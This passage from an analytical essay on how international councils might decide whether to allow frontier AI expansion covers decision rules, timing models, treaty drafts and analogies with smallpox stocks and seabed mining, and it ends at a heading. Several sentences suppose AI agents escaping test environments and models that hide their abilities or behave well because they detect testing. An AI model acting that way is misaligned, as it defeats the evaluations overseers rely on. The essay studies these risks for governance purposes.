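The burden of proof can also pass back and forth. The developer first presents a safety case. A critic must then name a specific defeater (a reason the case may fail), because otherwise general unease would be enough to block any expansion. The developer must then answer that defeater. This is fairer to developers than an open-ended demand for reassurance, but it works only if critics can see enough of the evidence to find defeaters.

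In practice, those who object to expansion still carry most of the burden of proof. In September Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards, and he has to persuade the court to intervene. OpenAI accepts the opposite rule for AI that improves itself without human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". It adds that the decision must rest on "informed democratic choices".

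### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, began signing a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that the ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement does not define either condition.

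To define a consensus, a council has to specify a group of scientists, a claim and a required level of agreement. It could, for example, ask a panel chosen in advance whether the chance that a particular system will cause a catastrophe is below 0.1 percent, and require nine in ten members to agree that it is. Today's experts would fall far short of this, since the worried group in the adversarial collaboration still put the risk from AI at 20 percent at the end of the project. The choice of panel would also affect the result, because employees of frontier laboratories might agree sooner than academics, or might know of problems that academics had missed.

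Public support is no easier to define. People who tell a poll they favour AI may not accept a stated risk of catastrophe from a superintelligence. Votes in elected parliaments, held after the safety case and the dissents had been published, would be better evidence of support. But voters in one country cannot consent on behalf of people elsewhere, and the statement does not specify whose support is necessary.

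Critics object that developers could never pass this test. They cannot test a superintelligence that they are forbidden to build, some scientists will always dissent, and supporters of the ban can always ask for more evidence. Part of this objection fails because the test requires only a "broad" consensus, which a few dissenters would not be enough to prevent. Scientists have also lifted a pause before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and by February 1975 they had agreed on conditions under which most of the experiments could resume. But the biologists could start with weakened bacteria in a sealed laboratory, and it is unclear whether experiments on weaker AI would show how a much more intelligent system behaves.

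Some supporters would reply that if nobody can provide the evidence, nobody should build the system. This position is coherent, particularly for someone who thinks extinction is likely, but it amounts to a ban with no foreseeable end, and its supporters should say so. Those who want the test to be passable need to say in advance what evidence would satisfy them. For instance, they might accept a safety case for a particular system if researchers who expected the case to fail had spent two years trying to refute it without success. Critics could then dispute whether two years is too long, which would be easier to settle than whether scientists will ever agree.

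## How to choose when the answers are still disputed

Experts may still be as divided after two years of trying to refute a safety case as they were at the start. A public body then has to allow the expansion, refuse it or wait longer, without agreement on how likely a disaster is. Several rules for making this choice exist, and they differ in how they treat the worst outcome, the missed benefits and the chance of learning more. They can therefore lead to different decisions even when everyone accepts the same facts.

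### A decision with invented payoffs

Suppose a council is deciding on one expansion. Allowing it is worth +10 if the system is safe and −200 if it is not. Refusing it is worth 0, and a year's delay subtracts 1 from the payoff. These payoffs are invented to make the rules easy to compare, and nobody has measured anything like them for a real system.

The most common rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, allowing it is worth:

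10 × (1 − p) − 200 × p = 10 − 210p

The expected value of allowing the expansion is zero when p is 10/210, or about 4.8 percent. The council should allow the expansion if p is lower and refuse it if p is higher. Pooling the three experts' answers of 0.1, 5 and 30 percent gives 2.7 percent by one formula and 11.7 percent by the other. Allowing the expansion is worth about +4.2 at the first figure and about −14.6 at the second, so the decision depends on which formula the council uses.

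With other payoffs, the two figures could lead to the same decision. The break-even probability is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, it would be 33 percent, and both figures would fall below it, which favours permission. If the loss were 2,000, the break-even would be 0.5 percent, and both would fall above it, which favours refusal. The two figures lead to different decisions only when the loss is between about 7.5 and 35 times the gain. A council could check whether it is in that range before debating how to pool the estimates.

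The deciding body would still have to say how bad the disaster would be, and there is no agreed value for the harm of human extinction. Anyone who counts extinction as infinitely bad must refuse expansion at any probability of extinction above zero. That position is hard to follow in practice, because it would also forbid any other activity with the slightest chance of ending humanity.

### Rules that ignore the probabilities

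A council that trusts none of the estimates can decide without them. The table shows what each choice yields, including a year's wait for a study that would show for certain whether the system is safe. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and the most that any choice would have yielded in the same circumstances.

| Choice | If safe | If unsafe | Largest regret | Expected value at 2.7% | Expected value at 11.7% |
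|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now | 10 | −200 | 200 | 4.2 | −14.6 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 9 | −1 | 1 | 8.7 | 7.8 |

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −200, 0 and −1, so the rule recommends refusal. It would still do so if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, or if the gain were a million instead of 10. This result assumes that refusal can never turn out badly. If the refused system could have helped to stop a pandemic, refusal has a terrible worst case too, and maximin may then recommend the opposite.

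Minimax regret picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example it favours waiting, with a regret of at most 1. It gives more weight to missed benefits than maximin does, but an applicant can manipulate it by adding a request it knows the council will reject. Suppose the council is choosing between refusal and a limited release worth 6 if the system is safe and −8 if it is not. Refusal could cause a regret of 6 and the limited release a regret of 8, so the council refuses. If the developer also applies for the full release, refusal could cause a regret of 10, while the largest regret from the limited release is still 8, so the council switches to the limited release.

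### The precautionary principle

Politicians are more likely to cite the precautionary principle than maximin. The principle's best-known version is Principle 15 of the declaration governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under it, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment.

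This is a weak form of the principle, because it removes one excuse for doing nothing but does not require any particular measure. Applied to AI, it would stop a council from refusing to pay for monitoring merely because the experts disagree. It would not settle whether to allow the expansion, and because it covers only "cost-effective" measures, the council would still have to weigh the payoffs.

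Strong forms of the precautionary principle require governments to prevent an activity that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and prevention is expensive. Many of them also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form but argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, because regulation, inaction and everything between them can cause serious harm. Strict drug approval protects patients from side effects, but some people die while they wait for a good medicine. Giving up nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this problem because they worry about some dangers and overlook others.

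Two philosophers have tried to rescue the precautionary principle. Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that governments use maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, only against realistic threats and only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what caution guarantees, and face bolder options that could have unacceptable outcomes. Daniel Steel argued in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that governments should apply the principle consistently, by demanding the same quality of evidence for the harm a measure might cause as for the harm it might prevent, and by rejecting any measure that the principle itself would condemn. If there is good evidence that agents escape their test environments but only speculation that a six-month delay would cause a comparable disaster, the principle can forbid expansion without also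 forbidding the delay.

These replies answer the charge that precaution forbids everything, but they make the case for precaution depend on how much the benefits matter, and people disagree about that too. A healthy person in a rich country may care little about what advanced AI could add to her life, which would satisfy Gardiner's second condition, but someone with an incurable disease may care about it more than anything else.

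### What waiting is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a different argument for caution in 1974, using the example of a government deciding whether to build on wilderness. If the government preserves the land, it can still build next year, but once it builds, it cannot restore the wilderness. Arrow and Fisher showed that a government that expects to learn more should count the loss of that choice against building, even if it is not averse to risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value.

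In the council's example, waiting a year for a perfect study is worth 9 − 10p. On the lower pooled figure, waiting is worth about 8.7, compared with 4.2 for allowing the expansion now. On the higher one, it is worth about 7.8, compared with 0 for refusing. People who disagree about whether to allow the system can therefore agree to wait. With these payoffs, waiting is the best choice for any probability between 0.5 and 90 percent, so of the three experts, only the one with the lowest estimate would go ahead at once. Waiting is still best on both pooled figures if the year's delay reduces the payoff by 5 instead of 1.

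The benefit comes from being able to act on the study's result. A council that has promised to allow the system next year, whatever the study finds, gets only 3.2 on the lower figure.

No existing study of AI would reveal the whole truth. Suppose this one catches half of all unsafe systems and never fails a safe one. If the system passes, the probability that it is unsafe falls from 2.7 to 1.4 percent on the lower estimate and from 11.7 to 6.2 percent on the higher one. The first result is below the 4.8 percent break-even and the second is above it, so the two sides would still disagree.

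For those who accept the lower figure, the study still justifies a year's wait, because waiting is now worth about 6.0 to them and allowing the expansion immediately only 4.2. Those who accept the higher figure would refuse the expansion even if the system passed, so the study cannot change their decision and the year would be wasted. They would need a study that catches about two thirds of unsafe systems, or a second study with different blind spots, which would reduce the 6.2 percent to 3.2 percent.

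Some faults appear only in use, so a council will not discover them while the system stays switched off. This weakens the argument for waiting, which depends on learning more in the meantime. Delay can also cause irreversible harm if patients die before a treatment becomes available.

### Models that put a price on delay

In the council's example, a year's delay counts as a loss of 1, with no explanation of where the number comes from. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate that loss. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) compares economic growth with the risk of extinction. In the simplest version of its model, each year of using AI makes people 10 percent richer and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to use AI before switching it off for good.

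Jones assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of death is then as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so the planner goes ahead. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so staying alive matters more in comparison. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

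How long the planner keeps using AI depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner uses AI for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times richer and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. If the value falls somewhat faster, which many economists find equally plausible, the planner stops after four or five years, with people 57 percent richer and a total extinction risk of about 4 percent. A council could therefore cite the same model for either policy, depending on which assumption it chose.

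Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses for safety work. According to an August 2025 correction to the post, a programming error had kept the original calculation from finding the best solution, and the solution from the new code includes a pause in some cases. A council that relies on such a model needs someone to check the code as well as the economics.

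Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI also makes people live longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds his model around longer life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. Under these assumptions, launching at once gives people alive today longer lives on average than never launching, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent.

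Bostrom's formula is the same as the council's, but the payoffs differ. His gamble could gain 1,360 years or lose 40, so the gain is 34 times the loss, whereas in the council's example the loss is 20 times the gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, Bostrom's threshold would fall to 33 percent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then calculates how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk each year. The table shows four of its results for cases where the remaining risk falls by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one.

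| Assumption | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every future year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The value of future years falls by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| People dislike gambling their lives for much longer ones | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

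Counting future generations changes the answer much more than any of these assumptions. Bostrom cites an earlier model in which the planner cares about humanity's survival and waits until another year of safety work would reduce AI risk by no more than the risk that other dangers pose in that year. Suppose other dangers, such as war and engineered diseases, have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year. If AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth a year, the planner would wait about 29 years, compared with eight months in the first row of the table. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reaches the same general conclusion that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous relative to everything else that threatens humanity, and tends to increase it if not.

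Bostrom's analysis counts the interests of existing people, including Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician. Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself imply a policy. The paper leaves out future people's interests, and its result depends heavily on a medical breakthrough that nobody can guarantee.

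The paper's discussion of when to pause is more useful to a council. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop it quickly and then hold it back for some months or a few years. He assumes, for example, that the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months. The advice to develop the system quickly depends on this assumption, which is a guess.

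In another version, the planner does not know the initial risk, which could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent, and learns about it by repeatedly running a test that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. As in the council's example, the tests are worth little unless the people in charge would act on a failure.

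Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could make things worse. Work might move to military programmes or to less careful countries. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI might advance abruptly when it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, but a council that wants to keep its options open should consider that a pause can remove some of them.

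### The smallpox virus that nobody destroyed

For more than 30 years, governments have put off deciding whether to destroy the last official stocks of live smallpox virus, which are held in one American and one Russian laboratory. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Destroying the stocks would prevent an escape but end any research that needs the live virus. The danger of an escape is real, since the last person to die of smallpox, in 1978, probably caught it from a laboratory in Birmingham.

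The WHO first planned to destroy the smallpox virus stocks in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. Its member states, meeting as the World Health Assembly, later chose 1999. That year, they allowed researchers to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001), and set up a new group of experts. In 2002 they stopped setting a deadline and would propose a new date once the WHO research programme had achieved enough for them to agree on one.

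By 2010 some advisers thought research on the smallpox virus had achieved enough. A review for the WHO found no essential public health purpose for the stocks (Asher, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, 2026). At the World Health Assembly the next year, Iran led the countries that wanted the stocks destroyed immediately, while the United States and Russia wanted to wait five years before choosing a date (The Moscow Times, 2011). The Assembly put off the choice for three years and reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed after "crucial research" (CIDRAP, *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction*, 2011). The virus was still in the American laboratory when the WHO inspected it this spring, and the inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026).

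The advisers' disagreement was narrower than the political one. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that at a meeting in September 2018, most members of WHO's advisory committee thought that developing safer vaccines no longer required live virus, except for studies already approved. They were divided on whether diagnostic tests still required it. Most thought that developing new antiviral drugs did require live virus, and they wanted a second drug that worked differently from the first.

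The clearest benefit of the delay was the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, which American regulators approved in July 2018. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020) explains that there were no smallpox patients to test it on, so the evidence that it works came entirely from animals, including monkeys infected with the live virus. By 2020 the manufacturer had supplied two million courses of treatment to the American stockpile. The delay also gave scientists time to study the virus's genes and improve diagnostic tests. Better vaccines arrived too, but they use a related virus, so keeping the stocks contributed less to them.

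No one yet knows how well tecovirimat would work in a human smallpox outbreak. Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn* reports that the drug was safe but did not speed recovery in trials on patients with mpox, a related disease. These trials weaken confidence in the animal results, though they do not show that the drug would fail against smallpox. WAM's *Russia registers new locally developed smallpox drug Neokh-14* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Russia registered a drug from its own repository laboratory. Neokh-14 is a close chemical relative of tecovirimat, so it does little to meet the committee's wish for a drug that works differently.

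Countries also do not share the benefits equally. In the debate recorded in WHO's *Provisional Summary Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2024), Thailand still wanted the virus destroyed. It argued that, until then, developing countries should get the resulting medicines cheaply, at the expense of the countries that insist on keeping the stocks. The council's example leaves out this problem because it uses a single cost of delay, which does not show who bears it and who benefits.

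Meanwhile, two developments changed the choice. In 2014, laboratory staff in Maryland found six forgotten vials that still contained live smallpox virus, which showed that destroying the official stocks might not destroy the last virus. Researchers then rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from purchased DNA fragments. The WHO forbids laboratories to recreate smallpox, but if others can do it the same way, destroying the stocks removes less of the danger. It also closes off less research, because a government could recreate the virus if it had to.

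Experts drew opposite conclusions from the possibility of recreating the smallpox virus. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* argues that it makes destroying the remaining stocks pointless. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* accepts that the virus could be recreated but favours destroying the stocks, partly because any new case would then have to be deliberate. The 2014 discovery of forgotten vials weakens that argument, since such a vial could also cause an outbreak.

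The postponement looks defensible so far. No escape from the two laboratories is known, and the world has a drug it would probably not have had otherwise. But the delay did not produce the agreement the Assembly was waiting for, because both sides kept drawing new arguments from new knowledge. Delay is also easier to defend for the virus than it would be for AI, because frozen virus does not become more capable while governments argue, and a government that keeps it need not fear rivals who go ahead anyway.

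### Expansion in stages

Instead of refusing or waiting, a council can allow a small expansion and use what it learns to decide on the next. Suppose a one-year pilot with 5 percent of the intended users reveals whether the system is safe, and an unsafe system does only 5 percent of the damage it would do at full scale. The pilot is then worth about 8.5 using the lower pooled figure and 6.7 using the higher one. That is slightly less than a perfect study conducted without releasing the system, but much more than allowing or refusing full deployment now.

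If an unsafe system could do all its damage during the pilot, for instance because it escapes or somebody steals it, the pilot is worth 3.2 on the lower figure, less than allowing the expansion at once. On the higher figure it is worth −15.6, far worse than refusing. Staging makes most sense when the damage grows with the number of users and the developer can stop it.

A small step can fail to protect anyone. In March 2006, for example, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals, but all six men suffered organ failure. The animals' immune systems had reacted differently, so the animal tests did not predict what would happen in humans. The doctors had also dosed the volunteers within minutes of each other, when waiting to see how the first man reacted would have spared the other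 five.

A small step in deploying AI may not show whether a larger one is safe. A pilot may have too few users to reveal rare failures; for example, a clean record among 1,000 users cannot rule out 300,000 incidents among 100 million. Some dangers arise only when many systems interact. A test of a single OpenAI agent could not have shown what some 1,200 of them would do once they could exchange messages. A weaker model may lack the ability that makes its successor dangerous, and a capable one may behave well in a pilot because it detects that it is being tested. If the next step is to publish the weights, a successful pilot with a hosted model is little evidence of what people will do once they can remove its safeguards.

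Before each stage, the developer should have to explain what the results can reveal about the next one, and the council should leave enough time for problems to appear. The council also has to track the total risk across all stages. If each of 30 stages has an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 26 percent. A council that judged every application separately could accept that total risk without ever voting on it. To prevent this, it could set a risk limit for the whole programme and subtract the estimated risk of each stage it allows.

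## Voting in an international council

States that decide jointly on a pilot, a training run or a risk limit need a voting rule and a default that applies when no option gets enough votes. These matter little when the members agree, but together they usually settle the outcome when the members are split, as governments probably will be over frontier AI. This is because the same votes can allow an expansion under one council's rules and block it under another's.

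### Five members, each wrong 30 percent of the time

Suppose a council has five members, and each of them misjudges 30 percent of unsafe steps and 30 percent of safe ones. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently. Under a simple majority, an unsafe step goes ahead if at least three of the five misjudge it, which has a probability of:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

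The council therefore allows 16 percent of unsafe steps and refuses 16 percent of safe ones, about half the error rate of a single member. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that larger groups of such members make fewer errors, and a council of 15 would be wrong 5 percent of the time.

Other thresholds reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other:

| Votes needed to allow a step | Unsafe steps allowed | Safe steps refused |
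|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (stopping it takes unanimity) | 83% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 (simple majority) | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 (allowing it takes unanimity) | 0.2% | 83% |

The best voting rule depends on how common unsafe steps are and how much damage they do. The invented payoffs used earlier were +10 for allowing a safe system and −200 for allowing an unsafe one. With those payoffs, if 2.7 percent of steps are unsafe, a simple majority averages 7.3 per application and a four-fifths rule averages 5.0. If 11.7 percent are unsafe, the four-fifths rule is slightly better, at 3.9 compared with 3.6. Requiring unanimity to allow a step does worse than either rule in both cases because it refuses so many safe steps. At 11.7 percent, it would do better than the four-fifths rule only if the loss from allowing an unsafe system were about 960 instead of 200.

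Many bodies require a supermajority, a share of votes well above half, for any decision. If this council needs four of its five votes either to allow a step or to refuse it, it will reach no decision in 44 percent of cases. If it needs all five, it will reach none in 83 percent. When the council reaches no decision, the default applies. Under the four-vote rule, the council allows 3 percent of unsafe steps if the default is refusal and 47 percent if the default is expansion. The European Union has had this problem when voting on genetically modified crops. Governments creating a new council should therefore negotiate the default at least as hard as the threshold.

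### Shared advice and votes by interest

Five governments that read the same advisory report do not judge independently. If they all follow the report, the council is wrong exactly as often as the report, whatever the voting rule. Suppose they follow it in half the cases and judge for themselves in the other half, and that the report and each government's own judgment are both wrong 30 percent of the time. A rule requiring unanimity to allow a step then lets through 15 percent of unsafe steps, compared with 0.2 percent if the governments always judged for themselves, and still refuses 57 percent of safe ones. A council that relies on unanimity for protection should pay for separate tests by different laboratories.

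Condorcet's result also requires that each member is more often right than wrong. A model that hides its abilities during testing could mislead most of them. If each member misjudges such a model 60 percent of the time, a majority of five gets it wrong in 68 percent of cases and a majority of 15 in 79 percent, so adding members makes a wrong decision more likely.

Some members will vote for their own interests regardless of the evidence. Suppose two of the five host large developers and always vote to allow, while a third always votes to refuse because it fears falling behind. Under a simple majority, the two remaining members decide, and an expansion goes ahead unless both oppose it. The council then allows 51 percent of unsafe expansions and refuses 9 percent of safe ones. If allowing an expansion requires unanimity, the third member can block every expansion, which gives it an incentive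 to demand chips or trade concessions in return for its vote.

Unanimity can also change how honest members vote. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer pointed out in 1998 that when a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote to acquit matters only if all the other jurors want to convict. Similarly, a council member's refusal matters only if the other four want to allow the step. In the case where 11.7 percent of steps are unsafe, a member whose own evidence points to danger would put the risk at only about 1 percent if she assumed that her four colleagues' evidence pointed to safety, so she might reasonably vote to allow the step. But if all five reason this way, none of them votes on her own evidence, and unanimity loses much of its value as a safeguard. Members could reduce this problem by publishing their separate assessments before they vote.

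### The price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyzed how many votes a group should require to make a decision. Raising the threshold reduces the harm that members suffer from being outvoted, and unanimity eliminates it. But a higher threshold also increases the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, most steeply near unanimity, when every member can hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimizes the sum of these two burdens, and it need not be a simple majority.

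In the five-member council, requiring a fourth vote improves the result by about 0.4 if 11.7 percent of steps are unsafe. A year's delay worsens the result by 1, so the improvement is lost if winning over the fourth member takes more than about four months. The theory also suggests using different thresholds for different decisions. A council could let a majority approve a small pilot that the developer can switch off, but require four fifths of the votes before anybody publishes a model's weights.

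The philosopher Brian Barry objected to unanimity rules in *Political Argument* (1965). He imagined five people in a railway compartment with no sign to tell them whether they may smoke. If they can ban smoking only by unanimous agreement, one smoker can impose smoke on the other four. The rule protects people from harmful decisions, but not from the harm of making no decision. A country that fears frontier AI is in the non-smokers' position today, since companies expand without asking any council. It would gain little from a veto over new limits and a great deal from a veto over new permissions, while the countries that host the companies have the opposite interest.

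### A council of two

The most detailed proposal for an AI council is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Its council has two members, the United States and China, and can change nothing unless both consent. The council can admit other members, though MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement acknowledges that it may never do so. Other countries that joined the agreement would accept the same limits but have no vote on them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a council reacts faster if fewer governments have to consent.

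The draft sets compute thresholds in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times that much. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to open its code and data to inspection, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. To prevent major upgrades of models whose weights are already public, the draft would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

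To enforce the limits, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, into monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a cluster just below that size could do a small run in secret but would struggle to complete a forbidden one.

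The draft has several defaults, and they do not all favour caution:

| Decision | Who has to agree | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Both inspectors | The run does not start |
| Keep an emergency change to a threshold | Both members | The old threshold returns after 30 days |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Both members | No inspection |
| Find that a country broke the agreement | Both members | No finding |
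| Attack a forbidden project as a last resort | The attacking state alone | – |

Both inspectors must approve a run before it can proceed. If each is independently wrong 30 percent of the time, they will allow 9 percent of unsafe runs and block 51 percent of safe ones. This strictness fits the agreement's aim of preventing superintelligence even if people lose some useful systems.

The rule for changing thresholds is weaker. The head of the agreement's technical body can tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both members approve it. Each member can veto the technical body's decisions, so either could apparently cancel the change sooner. A fixed threshold also becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate,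 a run at the limit three years from now could achieve what takes 27 times as much computing today. The draft restricts research to slow this progress. If the restrictions fail, a member that wants more capable AI could eventually get it by blocking every reduction of the threshold.

Scher and colleagues modelled their draft's inspections of suspected sites on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The draft would let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own data centre. It partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns, which they can compare with their own intelligence.

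It also lets any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project sabotage or bomb the project as a last resort, without first asking the council. The attacker must publicly state its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but if a finding requires consensus, either of the two members can block a finding against itself. A member that failed to get agreement for an inspection could therefore still attack the site it wanted to inspect, which is dangerous when both members have nuclear weapons.

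Scher and colleagues call the text illustrative and its numbers guesses, and they expect governments to split its contents across several agreements. They concede monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, but think those governments would benefit more from an unregulated race. The scheme also depends on powerful AI continuing to need many specialised chips. As of mid-2025, they thought neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

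The draft relies mainly on compute thresholds, which outside critics have questioned. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for such thresholds to work well. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them the same year, but mainly as a first filter for models that need a closer look. The draft uses them that way between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but above 10²⁴ the amount of compute usually decides the outcome by itself. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they use compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

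### The same treaty with 15 votes

An earlier draft treaty, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, has a very different council. Its 15 members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others, elected for two years with seats for every region. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. If they do not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change the thresholds for every country in the treaty, even if the United States and China both objected. A majority could also order an inspection in either country.

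This council could act when the two powers disagree, but they would have less reason to join or obey it. The later version is more likely to keep them as members but less likely to act on anything they dispute. Neither design is clearly better. The two-member council is safer if the existing limits are strict enough that deadlock does little damage. But if algorithms improve quickly and the limits have to keep up, its inability to outvote either member is a serious weakness.

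An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also put the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and proposed regulating systems from 10²¹ FLOP upwards. A future agency would adjust both numbers and could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Governments would negotiate the agency's design later, presumably including whose votes would decide what counts as compelling evidence.

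### Advice that stands unless the Council rejects it

The International Seabed Authority already decides whether companies may mine the ocean floor beyond national waters, using technology whose effects are disputed and possibly irreversible. A commission of 41 experts examines each application, and a Council of 36 states makes the decision.

Under a 1994 agreement, a plan that the commission recommends for approval goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's four voting chambers. Three of these chambers have only four members each, representing the largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the major exporters. If two of the four investor states support a plan, the other 34 members of the Council cannot stop it.

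The agreement, which the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library reproduces, normally gives the Council 60 days to decide. If it does not decide in that time, a favourable recommendation from the commission stands. If the commission advises against the plan or makes no recommendation, the Council may still approve it, but the supporters need the two-thirds majority. If the Council split 18 to 18, the plan would therefore pass only if the commission had recommended it. The commission decides by a simple majority, so a single expert's vote can determine whether the plan's supporters or its opponents need the two-thirds majority.

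Under such a rule, advisers who were supposed to assess evidence also decide how much risk is acceptable, unless an exceptionally large majority of governments objects. This gives companies and governments a strong reason to influence who sits on the commission. It also lets council members who dislike a plan avoid a fight by saying that the experts recommended it. But the rule stops governments from rejecting a sound application for political reasons, and investors might not spend money on exploration without that assurance.

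In July 2026 the commission recommended extending three exploration contracts. One belonged to Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The Authority was already investigating whether the subsidiary had complied with its contract, because a sister company had applied to the US government for permission to mine many of the same areas. The United States is not a party to the law of the sea convention, which gives the Authority its powers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that Costa Rica and Chile wanted contractors' past compliance to count in such decisions. Greenpeace reminded the Council that it had the right to question a recommendation. Many delegations preferred to treat the investigation separately, and the Council extended all three contracts.

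Greenpeace called the decision a "dangerous precedent", according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The case is weaker evidence against the voting rule than it may seem, because the Council was extending contracts rather than approving new plans, and the Authority had found that Nauru Ocean Resources met the criteria for renewal. The Council might have decided the same way under another rule. The case still shows how hard it is for a council to treat a technical recommendation as just one of several considerations.

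The Council has been writing rules for commercial mining since 2014, and in July it again failed to finish them. The 1994 agreement limits how long delay can protect the 46 countries that want a moratorium or a pause. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to complete the rules. That period ended in 2023, and the Council must now consider and provisionally approve applications even without finished rules, though its members dispute how far this obliges them to approve. If an AI council accepted a similar deadline, its default could change from refusal to permission while it was still negotiating.

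A council that wants technical advice but also wants to keep the final decision could reverse the Seabed Authority's rule. Advice against an expansion would stand unless two thirds of the members overruled it, while an expansion the experts supported would still need to pass a normal vote. This would protect the public from a council that ignores a warning, but it would also give a handful of overcautious experts nearly a veto, so the members would have to choose the experts carefully.

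### Who should have a seat

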